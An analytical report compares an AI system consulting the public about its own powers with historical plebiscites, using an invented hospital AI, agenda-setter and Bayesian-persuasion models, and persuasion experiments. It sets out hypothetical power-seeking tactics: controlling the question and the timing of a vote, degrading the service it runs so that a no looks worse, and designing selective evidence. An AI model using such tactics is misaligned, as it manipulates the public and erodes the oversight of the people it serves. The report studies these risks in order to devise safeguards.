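# AI consulting the public on its own authority: where the comparison with plebiscites holds and where it fails

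## What a plebiscite is, and what it would mean for an AI to hold one

A plebiscite is a popular vote that those in power call when they choose, on a question they have written. Rulers have used such votes to win approval for things they had already done, and often to gain more power. Similarly, an AI system that already makes some decisions for a city, a company or a country could ask the people affected to approve or widen its powers, and its defenders could then cite the result. The weight that result would deserve depends on why plebiscites have a bad reputation and whether the same reasons apply to an AI system.

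### Who starts the vote, and who writes the question

A referendum is any popular vote on a question, as opposed to a vote for candidates. Referendums differ in who starts them and who writes the question. In a citizen-initiated vote, people outside government do both. Swiss citizens, for example, can trigger a national vote on their proposed amendment to the federal constitution by collecting 100,000 signatures within eighteen months. In Ireland, parliament writes constitutional amendments, but the government must hold a vote on each one. In a plebiscite, those in power decide whether to hold a vote and also write the question.

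Scholars use "plebiscite" in two ways, and *Authority Referendum*, part of Direct Democracy Navigator's online database of popular votes, collects several examples. Some political scientists apply the word to any one-off vote that state authorities launch, binding or advisory, on any subject. Others keep it for votes that strengthen a ruler's hold on power. The Latin *plebis scitum* meant a decree of the common people, but Caesar and Pompey used the procedure for their own ends in the last years of the Roman Republic, and later writers associated the word with the Bonapartes and Nazi Germany. *Authority Referendum* rejects the word as too compromised by this history and uses "authority referendum" instead. The word can still be an accusation. When Charles de Gaulle held a series of referendums in France between 1958 and 1969, his opponents campaigned against the "referendum-plebiscite".

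In this report, "plebiscite" has the wide sense of any vote called from above, and the main case is a vote on a ruler's own person or powers. This wide sense has the advantage of leaving open whether such votes are bad, and some probably are not. For example, a government that chooses to ask voters about a treaty, and words the question itself, has held a plebiscite in this sense, and there may be little wrong with that.

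### The French votes of 1851 and 1852

French voters elected Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte, the nephew of Napoleon I, as president on 10 December 1848. His term was four years, and the constitution barred him from standing again until four more had passed, according to Fondation Napoléon's *Les "2-Décembre" napoléoniens* (2019). On 2 December 1851 he carried out a coup, dissolved the National Assembly and decreed a vote. On 20 and 21 December, Frenchmen over 21 answered yes or no to a text stating that the French people wished to maintain his authority and gave him the power to write a new constitution on lines he had set out on the day of the coup. The official count was 7,481,231 yes and 647,292 no, or 92% in favour. Eleven months later the Senate, most of whose members he had appointed, passed a measure restoring the Empire. On 21 and 22 November 1852 voters approved a hereditary imperial title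 for him by 7,824,189 to 253,145, about 97%, and on 2 December he became Napoleon III.

These were not free votes. In December 1851 the government had about a third of the country under a state of siege, and most opposition newspapers had disappeared. Soldiers voted first and without secrecy. Officials printed only yes ballots, so a man who wanted to vote no had to supply his own. Even so, the majority was probably real. French historians later used the archives to build an index of support for each department. In departments that had seen no uprising, the index was nearly the same where the government had imposed a state of siege (68.0) as where it had not (68.9). The novelist George Sand, a republican, wrote in the spring of 1852 that there had been plenty of terror and slander, but that the people would have voted the same way without them. If she was right, the objection to the 1851 vote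 cannot be only that the total was false, and a plebiscite can be objectionable even when most voters wanted what they voted for.

### Authority, legitimacy and consent

On 31 December 1851, Louis-Napoléon said that more than seven million votes had just absolved him, as though winning the plebiscite had turned his wrongful seizure of power into rightful rule. We need a few distinctions to judge whether a vote can do that.

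Authority is the right to make decisions that others ought to accept. It is different from the ability to impose them. A robber who makes a shopkeeper empty the till has no authority over her, but a judge who orders her to pay a debt normally does.

A power is legitimate if it is rightfully held. Perceived legitimacy is the public's belief that a power is rightfully held, and the public can be wrong, for example by supporting a usurper or losing confidence in a lawful government. Polls can measure this belief but not legitimacy itself, which is a question of what is right.

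Consent is agreement that is informed, free and given with an acceptable alternative. It changes what someone else may do. For example, a patient's consent makes a surgeon's cut an operation rather than an assault. A signed consent form does not have that effect if the surgeon hid the risks or threatened to withhold all other treatment. Similarly, a count of yes votes does not by itself establish consent. It is decent evidence of perceived legitimacy if people could speak their minds, but it is evidence of consent only if they also understood the question and could live with the result of saying no.

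### An invented hospital system, and three ways it might ask

Suppose a city lets an AI system decide how to spend 10% of its health budget, while officials decide the rest. This invented system, "the hospital AI", will be the running example. The median resident would like it to decide 40%, meaning that at least half of residents would give it that share or more and at least half would give it that share or less. The hospital AI asks for more than its 10%. The request has some basis, since many residents want it to have more. But "the hospital AI asks" could describe different arrangements, and a different party would have the ruler's role in each.

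The city's elected council might want the change and use the AI to consult residents. The AI interviews them, sorts their replies and drafts a summary. The council decided to ask and chose the question, so it fills the ruler's role, and the AI does the work of pollsters and clerks. A company could use an AI in the same way. Companies have already consulted the public about AI. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, worked with the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project to convene about 1,000 Americans to help revise Claude's constitution, the document that sets out the model's values. A critic writing in Obsolete, a newsletter on the AI industry, objects that the company alone decides whether and how to use what people tell it, and calls the exercise little more than dressed-up market research. That objection is to the company's control over the results, and it would apply equally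 if people had run every step. The participants were also asked about Claude's values, not Anthropic's right to set them, so the exercise was not a plebiscite on the company's powers. The critic's deeper complaint is that the industry never asks anyone that larger question.

Alternatively, the AI is an adviser. The hospital AI reports to the council that it could do more good with a larger share, and recommends that the council ask the residents. The council can refuse, rewrite the question or put the vote off for a year. Formally, the council is the ruler and the AI is something like a minister with a proposal. How far this is true in practice depends on the council. In November 1852 the French Senate formally proposed restoring the Empire, but hardly anyone would say the senators were really behind it. If the council puts whatever the AI recommends to a vote, the AI has taken over the ruler's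 role and the council has the role the Senate had in 1852.

In the remaining arrangement, the AI acts alone. It writes to the residents on its own initiative, counts the answers and, after a yes, starts moving money that officials used to control. The AI fills the ruler's whole role because it decides to ask, writes the question, seeks the power and judges what the answer permits. This is a self-initiated consultation, meaning a vote, poll or set of interviews that a body starts about its own powers. It is the arrangement closest to the plebiscite of December 1851 and, as far as public reports show, is still hypothetical. The asker is whoever plays this role, whether a ruler, a company or an AI system. Saying that an AI asker "wants" power means, for now, only that it acts to get it.

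### Handing off trust and handing off decisions

In March 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development at the AI Futures Project, drew a distinction that helps specify what a yes would give the hospital AI. He separated two things that people conflate when they speak of a "handoff" to AI. People hand off trust when they put an AI system in a position to do them serious harm and rely on it not to. They hand off decisions when they let the system decide for itself, including when a person formally signs off but in practice approves whatever it recommends.

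Handoffs of trust and of decisions can each be small or large. A programmer who lets an AI write most of her code hands off a little trust, because it could have planted security holes that she would miss. If she also stops choosing how to organise the program, she hands off some decisions. At the large end, a handoff of trust leaves AI systems able to take over the world if they tried, and a handoff of decisions leaves them steering society. One kind of handoff can happen without the other. Kokotajlo compares this to a nonprofit's board choosing a chief executive. A candidate may be entirely honest, obey the board and leave when dismissed, and still have values that would take the organisation somewhere the board does not want to go. The board could trust that candidate and be right not to hand over the decisions.

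The hospital AI has already been handed a small share of decisions, its 10%, and a vote would be about enlarging that share. The city can hand it trust without a vote. If the system also keeps the accounts that auditors use to check its spending, the city has handed off trust, perhaps without anyone noticing. The order of the two handoffs matters a good deal. When French voters were asked in December 1851 who would write the constitution, which is a matter of decisions, Louis-Napoléon already had the army and had dismissed the Assembly, so he could do without the approval they were voting on.

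One critic of the distinction replied to Kokotajlo that the employees of any company could wreck it if they all acted together, yet it seems odd to say that the shareholders have handed trust to them, because so many incentives and checks stand in the way. On this view, it is better to ask how much oversight remains than to look for a moment of handoff. That seems right about the boundary, and it suggests treating both trust and decisions as matters of degree. Another reader pointed out that a president who makes every decision personally, but relies on briefings written by an AI, may in effect have handed off those decisions. The same could happen to the council that takes the hospital AI's advice.

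Kokotajlo tentatively expects the people who run AI programmes to hand off trust too early, while the risks are still high, and decisions too late, when human sign-off mostly slows things down. Anyone who agrees with him has a reason to want some way for the public to grant decisions to an AI, and so to care whether a vote could do this. Whether people should be able to take such a grant back is a separate question.

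### The dispute of November 2026

People are already arguing about whether to hand authority to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for the news site Axios on 25 November 2026 a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems, meaning systems far more capable than people. Her sources were unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. She also cited public remarks by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, including one that society will want to turn "life-critical" cases over to AI. A spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei answered the same day in a post that appears in full in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human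 Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. He called turning over governance to AI "a terrible idea" and wrote that advocates of autocracy have always promised better and faster decisions, and that the argument against them "applies word for word against governance by AI".

The denial is good evidence of Amodei's stated position. It doesn't show what some of his employees say to one another, and Mills's unnamed sources are weak evidence of how widely they say it. Amodei's post defends one of his earlier remarks, on autonomous weapons, although an AFP reporter wrote in The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* that he had not addressed them. His remark about life-critical cases is probably covered by a distinction he draws elsewhere in the post between governing and carrying out specific tasks, such as driving a car or designing a drug. He opposes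 letting AI govern and has mixed views on letting it carry out such tasks.

The hospital AI could be seen as either performing a task or governing. Choosing a bandage supplier looks like a task, but deciding how much of a city's money goes to cancer care and how much to mental health looks like governance. A system could move from one to the other as its share of the budget grows, without anyone declaring the change.

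OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Amodei wants legitimate democratic processes to govern AI, and thinks AI could help citizens find common ground while people keep the political decisions. Neither describes a procedure for a public to grant or refuse authority to an AI system. The critic in *Obsolete* comes closer. He asks Amodei whether any public, in a citizens' assembly or a national referendum, would choose to allow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. He clearly suspects that none would.

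Authority could also pass to AI without anyone being asked. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, describes how in OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that gives his own views and not the company's. If firms that run without people outperform firms that keep them, owners have a strong reason to give up control. If this happens across the economy, people lose their primacy over commerce and perhaps over politics. Ball thinks many in the field expect something like this but seldom say so. The example of Louis-Napoléon makes it easy to forget that even a badly run vote has an advantage over this outcome, because it gives people a chance to refuse.

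### A test for the comparison

The comparison with plebiscites can mislead in two ways. An AI system may resemble a ruler in some respect that does no harm, or it may lack a ruler's most visible tools and still do the same damage. Throughout this report, a feature of plebiscites carries over to an AI only if whatever made it objectionable when a ruler used it is also present in the AI's case.

The objection to holding the 1851 vote under a state of siege was that it could frighten people out of voting no. The hospital AI commands no troops, so this objection doesn't apply to it unless residents have reason to fear that a no would push them down the waiting list for surgery. The AI doesn't issue yes-only ballots either, but the objection to those was that voting no took more effort than voting yes. That objection would apply in full if the AI sent residents a message they could accept with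 one tap but refuse only by writing to the council.

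## Control over the question and the date

Agenda control is the power to decide what people vote on, how the question is worded, when they vote, and what happens if they say no. If the hospital AI acted alone, it would make the first three choices, and it would also make the fourth unless the city stopped it.

Different people often control the question and the date. In March 2026 Italy voted on a reform separating the careers of judges and prosecutors, after parliament had passed it without the two-thirds majority that would have made a vote unnecessary. The government could choose a Sunday between 50 and 70 days after calling the vote, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *From the World Cup to the total solar eclipse*. But in February an office of the Court of Cassation, one of the country's highest courts, replaced the question with a version by fifteen jurists that listed the constitutional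 articles the reform would change, as Cottone (2026) reported in *Referendum, the Cdm integrates the question after reformulation. Mattarella signed the Dpr*. The government adopted the new wording but kept its date. The constitutional lawyer Michele Ainis thought a new question required a new date, while Stefano Ceccanti, a professor who supported the reform, thought the decree needed only an update. The reform lost, with almost 54% voting no in the final count, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Italian voters reject judicial reform in a setback for Premier Giorgia Meloni* (2026).

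Rosenthal (2012) observes in *The Setter Model* that agenda control is present in every political process that involves voting. An objection to agenda control in a consultation by an AI must therefore concern what the asker can gain by writing the question, not the fact that somebody had to write it.

### The setter model

The economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal worked out how large that gain can be. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), they considered an official, such as a school superintendent, who proposes a budget that residents can only accept or reject. This official, whom they called the setter, wants the largest budget that will pass. If residents reject it, spending goes to a fallback set by law, perhaps last year's budget or nothing at all. Residents can't hold out for the budget they would like best, because nobody else may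 propose an alternative. Romer and Rosenthal thought such officials might value extra spending highly because they sincerely believe in the service they provide.

The hospital AI's present figure is 10%, and the median resident wants 40%. If residents dislike too much and too little equally, she will accept anything up to 70%, which is as far above her wish as 10% is below it. (At exactly 70% she is indifferent, and Romer and Rosenthal count an indifferent voter as a yes.) Everyone who wants more than 40% will also accept 70%, because it is nearer to their wish than 10% is. At least half of the residents therefore vote yes, and the AI gets 70%.

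Now suppose the council puts 70% to a vote against 40%. Everyone who wants 40% or less prefers 40%, and that is again at least half of the residents. Nobody has changed their mind since the first vote. A yes to 70% shows only that at least half of the residents preferred it to staying at 10%.

The highest share that passes is twice the share the median resident wants, minus the fallback, which is the share the AI keeps after a no. Here that is 2 × 40 − 10 = 70. If a no would also end the AI's present 10%, the fallback is zero and residents accept up to 80%. Lowering the fallback by one point therefore raises the highest share that passes by one point. If the fallback were 40% or more, the AI could not raise its share.

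Romer and Rosenthal assume only that each voter has a favourite level of spending and likes other levels less the further they lie from it on the same side. The exact figures also require the median resident to mind an excess and a shortfall of the same size equally. If she minded an excess twice as much, she would refuse anything above 55%, or above 60% if a no vote ended the AI's role. The worse fallback would still raise the highest share that passes, and Romer and Rosenthal prove this without assuming symmetry.

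The gain also depends on what the setter wants. An AI that wanted exactly what the median resident wants would ask for 40%, and its control over the question would do residents little harm. The model also covers only one vote. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, find that a setter who can keep making proposals to a legislature gets her favourite outcome whatever the starting point, under conditions they think hold in many settings.

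The model implies that voters can be better off when the setter may spend some money without asking them. Romer and Rosenthal suggested a test in Oregon, where school districts could spend up to a legal limit without a vote. The limit grew by 6% a year from a base tied to each district's spending in 1916. Some districts had a comfortable base, while others had almost none and had to ask voters for money every year, with a fallback near zero if they refused. The model predicts that, other things equal, districts with almost no base would spend more. This prediction was still untested in the 1978 article.

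The same consequence follows if a cautious city, as a safeguard, ends the AI's role automatically unless residents renew it. Romer and Rosenthal made a similar point about "zero-base" budgeting, a 1970s proposal to make US federal programmes justify their whole budgets at every review. If an agency writes its own proposal and legislators are unwilling to let the programme end, the threat of zero funding helps the agency. With an expiry date, the most the hospital AI can win rises from 70% to 80%. The expiry date may still be worth having, but only if someone other than the AI writes the renewal question.

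### Wording, and what people think a no will do

The evidence that wording decides votes is weaker than one might expect. Gherghina and Qvortrup (2024), in *Compulsory voting, economic conditions and turnout*, collected 154 national votes on constitutional changes held in 57 democracies between 1980 and 2022, of which 110 passed. They excluded Switzerland because its many votes would have dominated the sample. They recorded whether each question contained a positive word such as "agree", "approve" or "support". The odds of a yes were about 50% higher with such a word in one version of their analysis and about 90% higher in the other, but neither estimate was statistically significant, so the votes are also consistent with no effect. Wording may still matter a great deal in particular disputes. Gherghina and Qvortrup cite research on Quebec that attributed 62% of the variation in support for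 sovereignty to factors related to the wording of the question.

A more serious problem arises when voters don't know what the fallback is. On 27 June 2015 the Greek prime minister, Alexis Tsipras, called a vote for 5 July on the terms that international creditors had set for a bailout. The question named two technical documents and asked whether Greece should accept them. Sottilotta (2017), in *The Strategic Use of Government-Sponsored Referendums in Contemporary Europe*, describes the vote as a bargaining move. The government campaigned for a no, and 61.2% voted that way. A few days later the government was negotiating again, and it eventually signed an agreement with possibly harsher conditions than those voters had rejected. Sottilotta concludes that the government had no good alternative ready if the creditors refused to give way. The option that most voters chose was therefore never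 really available.

Eight days is also little time to think about two technical documents. The *Revised Code of Good Practice on Referendums*, a set of standards for running such votes, recommends that the process take at least several months and sets a minimum of four weeks between calling a vote and holding it. It also warns authorities against delaying a vote indefinitely, which is another way to use control of the date.

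### Choosing the day

Many political scientists suspect that governments hold votes when they expect to win. Sottilotta cites Matt Qvortrup's count of referendums between 1945 and 1997, in which only five of 25 government-controlled votes went against the government. That fits the suspicion, although losing a fifth of these votes suggests that governments had limited control over the results.

Research on whether the date affects the result is mixed. Gherghina and Qvortrup quote an estimate by the political scientist David Altman that a vote called by the government or required by law has a 70% chance of success in a government's first 100 days. The chance falls below 50% after 1,600 days, a little over four years. If this "honeymoon" effect exists, a government that can choose its date should ask early. But Gherghina and Qvortrup found no sign in their 154 votes that time in office made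 a difference. A yes was more likely where voting was voluntary, where turnout was lower and where inflation was higher. Some of the disagreement may arise because most of the votes they studied were required by law, while Altman studied referendums more generally.

On the inflation result, Gherghina and Qvortrup suggest that people in economic difficulty may be more willing to try a constitutional change, even one unrelated to the economy. They note that this could help those who put proposals to a vote. A hospital AI could similarly time a consultation for a bad winter, when residents might blame the officials who control the other 90% of the budget.

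Counts of votes won and lost leave out the votes that governments decided not to hold. *International Treaty Ratification and Party Competition* (Dür and Konstantinidis, 2012) partly avoids this problem by examining whether 175 parties in 24 countries favoured a referendum on the European Union's Constitutional Treaty. The treaty, signed in October 2004, reached each member state at a different point between national elections, and no single government had chosen that point. Parties were least likely to want a referendum in the middle of the electoral cycle, so they do seem to take timing into account. The study is weaker evidence on whether a well-chosen date wins votes, since it treats the date as given.

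Recent votes suggest that choosing the date gives a government only a limited advantage. *The World of Referendums* (Labud, Koelewijn and colleagues, 2026) lists four questions that Ecuador's authorities put to voters in November 2025, including one on allowing foreign military bases. Voters rejected all four. In Guinea, a constitution proposed by the ruling junta passed with 89%, but the junta had much more than the date in its favour, since it had severely restricted the media and opposition groups boycotted the vote.

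A government that loses a vote has not always miscalculated. Singh (2025), in *Dealers of Direct Democracy*, built a formal model in which leaders call a vote only if it improves their chances of re-election. In the model, some leaders gamble on a vote they are likely to lose, because it takes an awkward issue out of the next election campaign. Singh did not test the model on data, but it is a reason not to assume that the Italian and Ecuadorian defeats were simple mistakes.

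### Forecasting the answer

Romer and Rosenthal assume that the setter knows exactly what voters want. Real governments don't, and their ignorance protects voters more than one might think. The hospital example shows how much if we make the setter unsure what voters want.

Suppose the AI knows only that the share of the budget the median resident wants lies between 30% and 50%, with every value equally likely. If it asks for 70%, it wins only when the median resident wants at least 40%, which is half the time. Otherwise it stays at 10%, so its average share is 40%. If it asks for 50%, it always wins, because even a median resident who wanted 30% would accept 50% over 10%. No other request gives it a higher average share. If the AI narrows the range to between 35% and 45%, its best request rises to 60%, and if it knows that the median resident wants exactly 40%, it asks for 70%. In this range,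 each point by which the AI reduces its maximum error adds two points to the share it can win and moves that share further from what the median resident wanted.

For this to matter, the AI would only have to forecast better than a cabinet with opinion polls. The hospital AI might well do so, since it handles residents' appointments and complaints every day and could notice a change of mood before a polling company did. It could also use that information to choose when to hold the consultation.

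However, there is reason to doubt that an AI would do much better, because predicting a vote means predicting who will turn up as well as what people think. In Italy turnout reached almost 59%, much higher than expected, and the campaign had turned the vote into a test of confidence in the prime minister. An AI that correctly forecast opinion on separating judges' and prosecutors' careers could still have got the result wrong. A vote on an AI's own powers would be even harder to predict, since the AI would have no earlier votes of that kind to learn from. Success at predicting answers to ordinary surveys would be only modest evidence that it could predict such a vote.

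An AI that accurately forecasts that the median resident wants 40% is well placed to ask for 40%. The forecast becomes dangerous when the AI can also make a take-it-or-leave-it request and wants more than residents would choose.

### An asker that runs the service

Romer and Rosenthal also assume that the law sets the fallback and that the setter can't change it. This assumption is even less accurate for the hospital AI, because the AI runs part of the service that residents would be left with if they voted no.

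In one of Romer and Rosenthal's examples, a highway department offers to replace an old bridge with a new one. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement the residents will approve. If it is bad enough, they will approve a new bridge that every resident would prefer to be smaller. Romer and Rosenthal treat the old bridge's condition as given, but a department that was also in charge of repairs could let the bridge rust to get a more expensive replacement approved.

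The hospital AI, like an official in charge of repairs, can influence what follows a no vote. The median resident wants it to have 40% of the health budget, and her vote depends on how bad a no would be for her, whatever the reason. If a no would be as bad as a share 30 points from the one she wants, she accepts anything up to 70%. If it would be as bad as a share 60 points away, she accepts 100%, and the AI gets the whole budget.

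The AI could make a no vote this bad on purpose, by running its share of the service poorly in the months before the vote. It could also happen without anyone intending it. If the city has dismissed the officials who used to do the AI's work, a no vote that ends the AI's role leaves nobody to do that work, and residents who understand this will vote yes to almost anything. This seems more likely, since organisations often stop paying for skills they no longer use. The handoff of trust described earlier would then have settled the vote on decisions before anyone asked a question.

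Rulers can also change what happens if the public votes no. After Louis-Napoléon's coup, a no vote could not simply restore the situation before it. But he needed an army to change what a no vote would mean, while the hospital AI would need only to do its ordinary work.

### Fixing the choices in advance

In other ways an AI is easier to constrain than a cabinet. The city could fix the date and the form of the question for any vote on the AI's share years ahead, before anyone can forecast the result. It could also store every draft of the question, along with the AI's forecast for each. Cabinets rarely leave such a record, because ministers settle much in conversation. If the AI had forecast a median wish of 40% but still asked for 70%, the council could see this before the vote and tell the residents.

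This advantage is real but limited. A law can also bind a government, as Italy's rules did with the wording and, more loosely, with the date. Stored drafts contain only what the AI wrote down, and it might arrive at 70% without recording why. An AI that runs a service could also prepare for a date fixed years ahead, for example by cutting waiting times in the month before the vote and letting them grow again afterwards.

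It also matters who keeps the records. In June 2025 Hungary's government ran a consultation called "Voks 2025", online and on paper, about whether Ukraine should join the European Union. Labud and colleagues report that it had no legal basis and that nobody could independently verify the results. The government claimed that 95% had said no, and the prime minister, Viktor Orbán, later cited the figure in his dealings with the EU. Orbán was not asking about his own powers, but if the hospital AI designed, sent out and counted a consultation itself, nobody could independently verify those results either, however thorough its records, unless someone else held them and could check the count.

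Letting others add options to the ballot would probably do more good than any record. Romer and Rosenthal note that where proposals compete, majority voting tends towards the median voter's wish. If a residents' group could put 40% on the ballot beside the AI's 70%, the AI would gain little from knowing exactly how much residents would put up with. But they also show that when the fallback is quite different from the options on offer, as with the old bridge, each option can lose to another and the voting may never settle. A setter always gets a decision, but for a question about who controls a city's health budget, the risk of not reaching one seems worth taking.

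The comparison with plebiscites therefore holds fully on agenda control when the hospital AI acts alone. A yes vote would be no better evidence of what residents want than it is in the superintendent's case, and it could be worse because the AI controls what happens if they vote no. The AI loses most of this control if the council itself writes the options, sets the date and keeps enough staff to take the service back, instead of passing on whatever the AI drafts.

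## Knowing more than the voters, and persuading them

Even if the council wrote the question and set the date, the hospital AI would know more about the health service than the residents who answer. It could also choose which facts they see, at least where the facts come from its own work, and it might argue better than anyone who opposed it.

A health minister who puts a reform to a vote knows more about hospitals than most voters do, and that is not objectionable in itself. Residents presumably want someone knowledgeable to run their budget. (A gap so wide that they couldn't follow an honest explanation would raise a separate problem about consent.) The asker's knowledge becomes a problem when residents can't find out for themselves whether wider powers would be good for them. Their decision then depends on the evidence the asker produces and on how well it argues.

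### Winning approval without a lie

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) proved in *Bayesian Persuasion* that an asker who never lies can still gain a great deal by choosing what evidence to produce. Their example is a prosecutor who decides whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to run, and must then report the full result to a judge. The judge knows that he wants a conviction. She starts out thinking there is a 30% chance the defendant is guilty, and she convicts if the evidence raises this to at least 50%. By designing the investigation well, the prosecutor gets a conviction 60% of the time.

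The same numbers apply to the hospital AI. Suppose residents think there is a 30% chance that wider powers would improve care, and will approve them if the chance reaches 50%. The AI proposes a public trial in which it controls more of the budget at a few hospitals for three months. It announces in advance that the trial will count as a success if waiting times fall, and it reports the result truthfully. Waiting times are certain to fall if wider powers would improve care, but there is still a three-in-seven chance that they fall if wider powers wouldn't, perhaps because the AI moves money away from care that the trial doesn't measure.

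Suppose 100 cities are in this position. In 30 of them wider powers would improve care, and all 30 trials succeed. In the other 70, three in seven trials succeed, or another 30. So 60 trials succeed, and wider powers would help in half of those cities. Residents who hear of a success correctly conclude that there is a 50% chance the powers would help, and they approve. In the 40 cities where the trial fails, residents know that the powers wouldn't help, and they refuse.

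With no trial, residents in all 100 cities would refuse. With a trial that always gave the right answer, they would approve in 30. With the AI's trial, they approve in 60, including 30 where the powers don't improve care.

The AI can't get more than 60 approvals from these residents. Evidence can raise their estimate in some cities only by lowering it in others, because the average over all 100 has to stay at 30%. Sixty cities at 50% and forty at zero give that average. The highest approval rate is therefore the chance residents start with divided by the chance they require. If they required a 75% chance, the AI could get at most 40 approvals, of which only 10 would be mistaken. Requiring stronger evidence does protect residents, although the AI would still get more approvals than the 30 a perfect trial would give it.

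The trial produces real information, but only the AI benefits from it. Without the trial, residents refuse everywhere, which is the right decision in 70 cities. With it, they rightly approve useful powers in 30 cities and rightly refuse useless ones in 40, which is again 70 right decisions. Counting right decisions is a fair measure because residents who approve when they think the powers are at least 50% likely to be useful must consider a wrong yes and a wrong no equally bad.

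Real residents would not all start at 30%. Alonso and Câmara, in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, study persuasion when people start from different beliefs. In the hospital example, a successful trial raises a resident who began at 40% to about 61%, but raises one who began at 20% to only about 37%, so the sceptic still votes no. But if the vote needs only a majority, the AI can design its trial for the median resident and ignore the sceptics.

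In *Bayesian persuasion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, an economist applied the model to persuasive AI and doubted that anyone could list all the possible states of the world in most practical cases. That seems right here, since wider powers might improve cancer care and harm mental health care. This difficulty makes the exact figures less reliable, but it doesn't help residents, because they would also find it harder to tell how much a success proves. If they believed that useless powers would pass the trial only one time in seven, a success would make them 75% confident that the powers were useful. The AI could then run a trial that always succeeds and win approval in every city.

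### How persuasive AI systems are

The prosecutor and the judge both reason perfectly, and neither is better at arguing. Several large experiments have tested whether AI systems are.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. In these, 19 AI models argued for assigned positions on 707 political issues, and participants rated their agreement before and after. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, people who had one moved an average of 9.4 percentage points towards the AI's position. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among those who initially disagreed. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the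 same model.

The models were most persuasive when the researchers told them to provide facts and evidence, but this made some of them less accurate. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time under this instruction and 78% under others. In the most persuasive settings, almost 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The inaccuracy itself doesn't seem to have been persuasive, since telling one model to make up information did not make it more persuasive. Persuasiveness depended on how many claims a model made, and models that made more claims also tended to make more mistakes.

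Tailoring an AI's message to each voter has so far added little to its persuasiveness. In the *Science* experiments, giving the models information about the person they were talking to added less than half a point on average. This is evidence against the common fear that an AI would win votes by tailoring, and against Altman (2026), who in *The AI Democracy Dilemma* expects it to be far more effective than broadcasting one message. Altman also worries that private conversations will replace a debate in which voters hear the same arguments, which would be a loss even if every conversation were identical.

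Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested chatbots before real votes in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025). Two months before the 2024 US presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans chatted with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of traditional campaign advertisements, according to the website The Doctor Will See You Now. The pro-Trump model moved Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Before national elections in 2025, similar conversations moved 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles by about 10 points.

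They also tested persuasion about a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs, with about 500 people. A model arguing in favour moved strong opponents by almost 15 points. A vote on the hospital AI's budget would probably resemble this measure more than a presidential election, because few residents would have a settled opinion about the budget.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The control group chatted with an AI about a topic unrelated to politics. The human persuaders competed for cash prizes, and some of them prepared in advance.

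| Human persuaders | Number | Effect compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters, who could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The AI still led by 4.1 points. When the researchers limited the AI to a debater's message length and speed, its lead disappeared. Normally the AI wrote about 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down.

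This suggests that a city could, as a safeguard, limit the length and speed of the hospital AI's messages about its own powers. The AI would then probably be about as persuasive as a very good human debater, which is still more persuasive than most residents who opposed it would be.

In the 2026 results, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied when more of the claims were false. If the hospital AI could persuade residents almost as easily when wider powers would harm them as when they would help, a yes vote would give the council very little evidence of which was true. The AI might be right, and its arguments might leave some residents better informed, but the vote would not be good evidence of either.

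### What the experiments leave open

The effects of a single conversation fade. In the *Science* experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month, and in the US election experiment about 34% remained after 41 days. In September 2026 Hackenburg, Wagner and their colleagues surveyed 2,782 of their participants again, five to ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

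This fading would be reassuring if the vote came ten months after the last conversation. But an AI that can talk to residents the day before the vote gets nearly the full effect, and it keeps the powers after the effect fades. Altman recommends a compulsory period of public debate between a citizens' initiative qualifying for the ballot and the vote. He gives Qatar as a warning. In November 2024, 90.6% of voters there approved ending legislative elections, only a few weeks after the emir announced the vote. A delay would help against the hospital AI too, but only if the AI had to stop campaigning during it. Nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations would keep the effect going.

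In *Automatic Authorities*, a philosophical account of power exercised through automated systems, Lazar (2024) points out that someone who can shift each voter by a fraction of a percent has little power over any of them but could decide an evenly divided election.

None of these experiments involved a vote with real consequences, and participants mostly reported their opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) did measure political behaviour, and found sizable effects on actions such as signing petitions. In the 2026 comparison with human persuaders, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and the AI raised donations by 21 percentage points of the bonus, compared with 7 for professional canvassers. But petitions and £1 donations are small commitments. Hackenburg and his colleagues also cite evidence that an AI's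 effect on opinions may not predict its effect on behaviour, so a shift of 13 points in agreement can't be read as a 13-point gain in votes.

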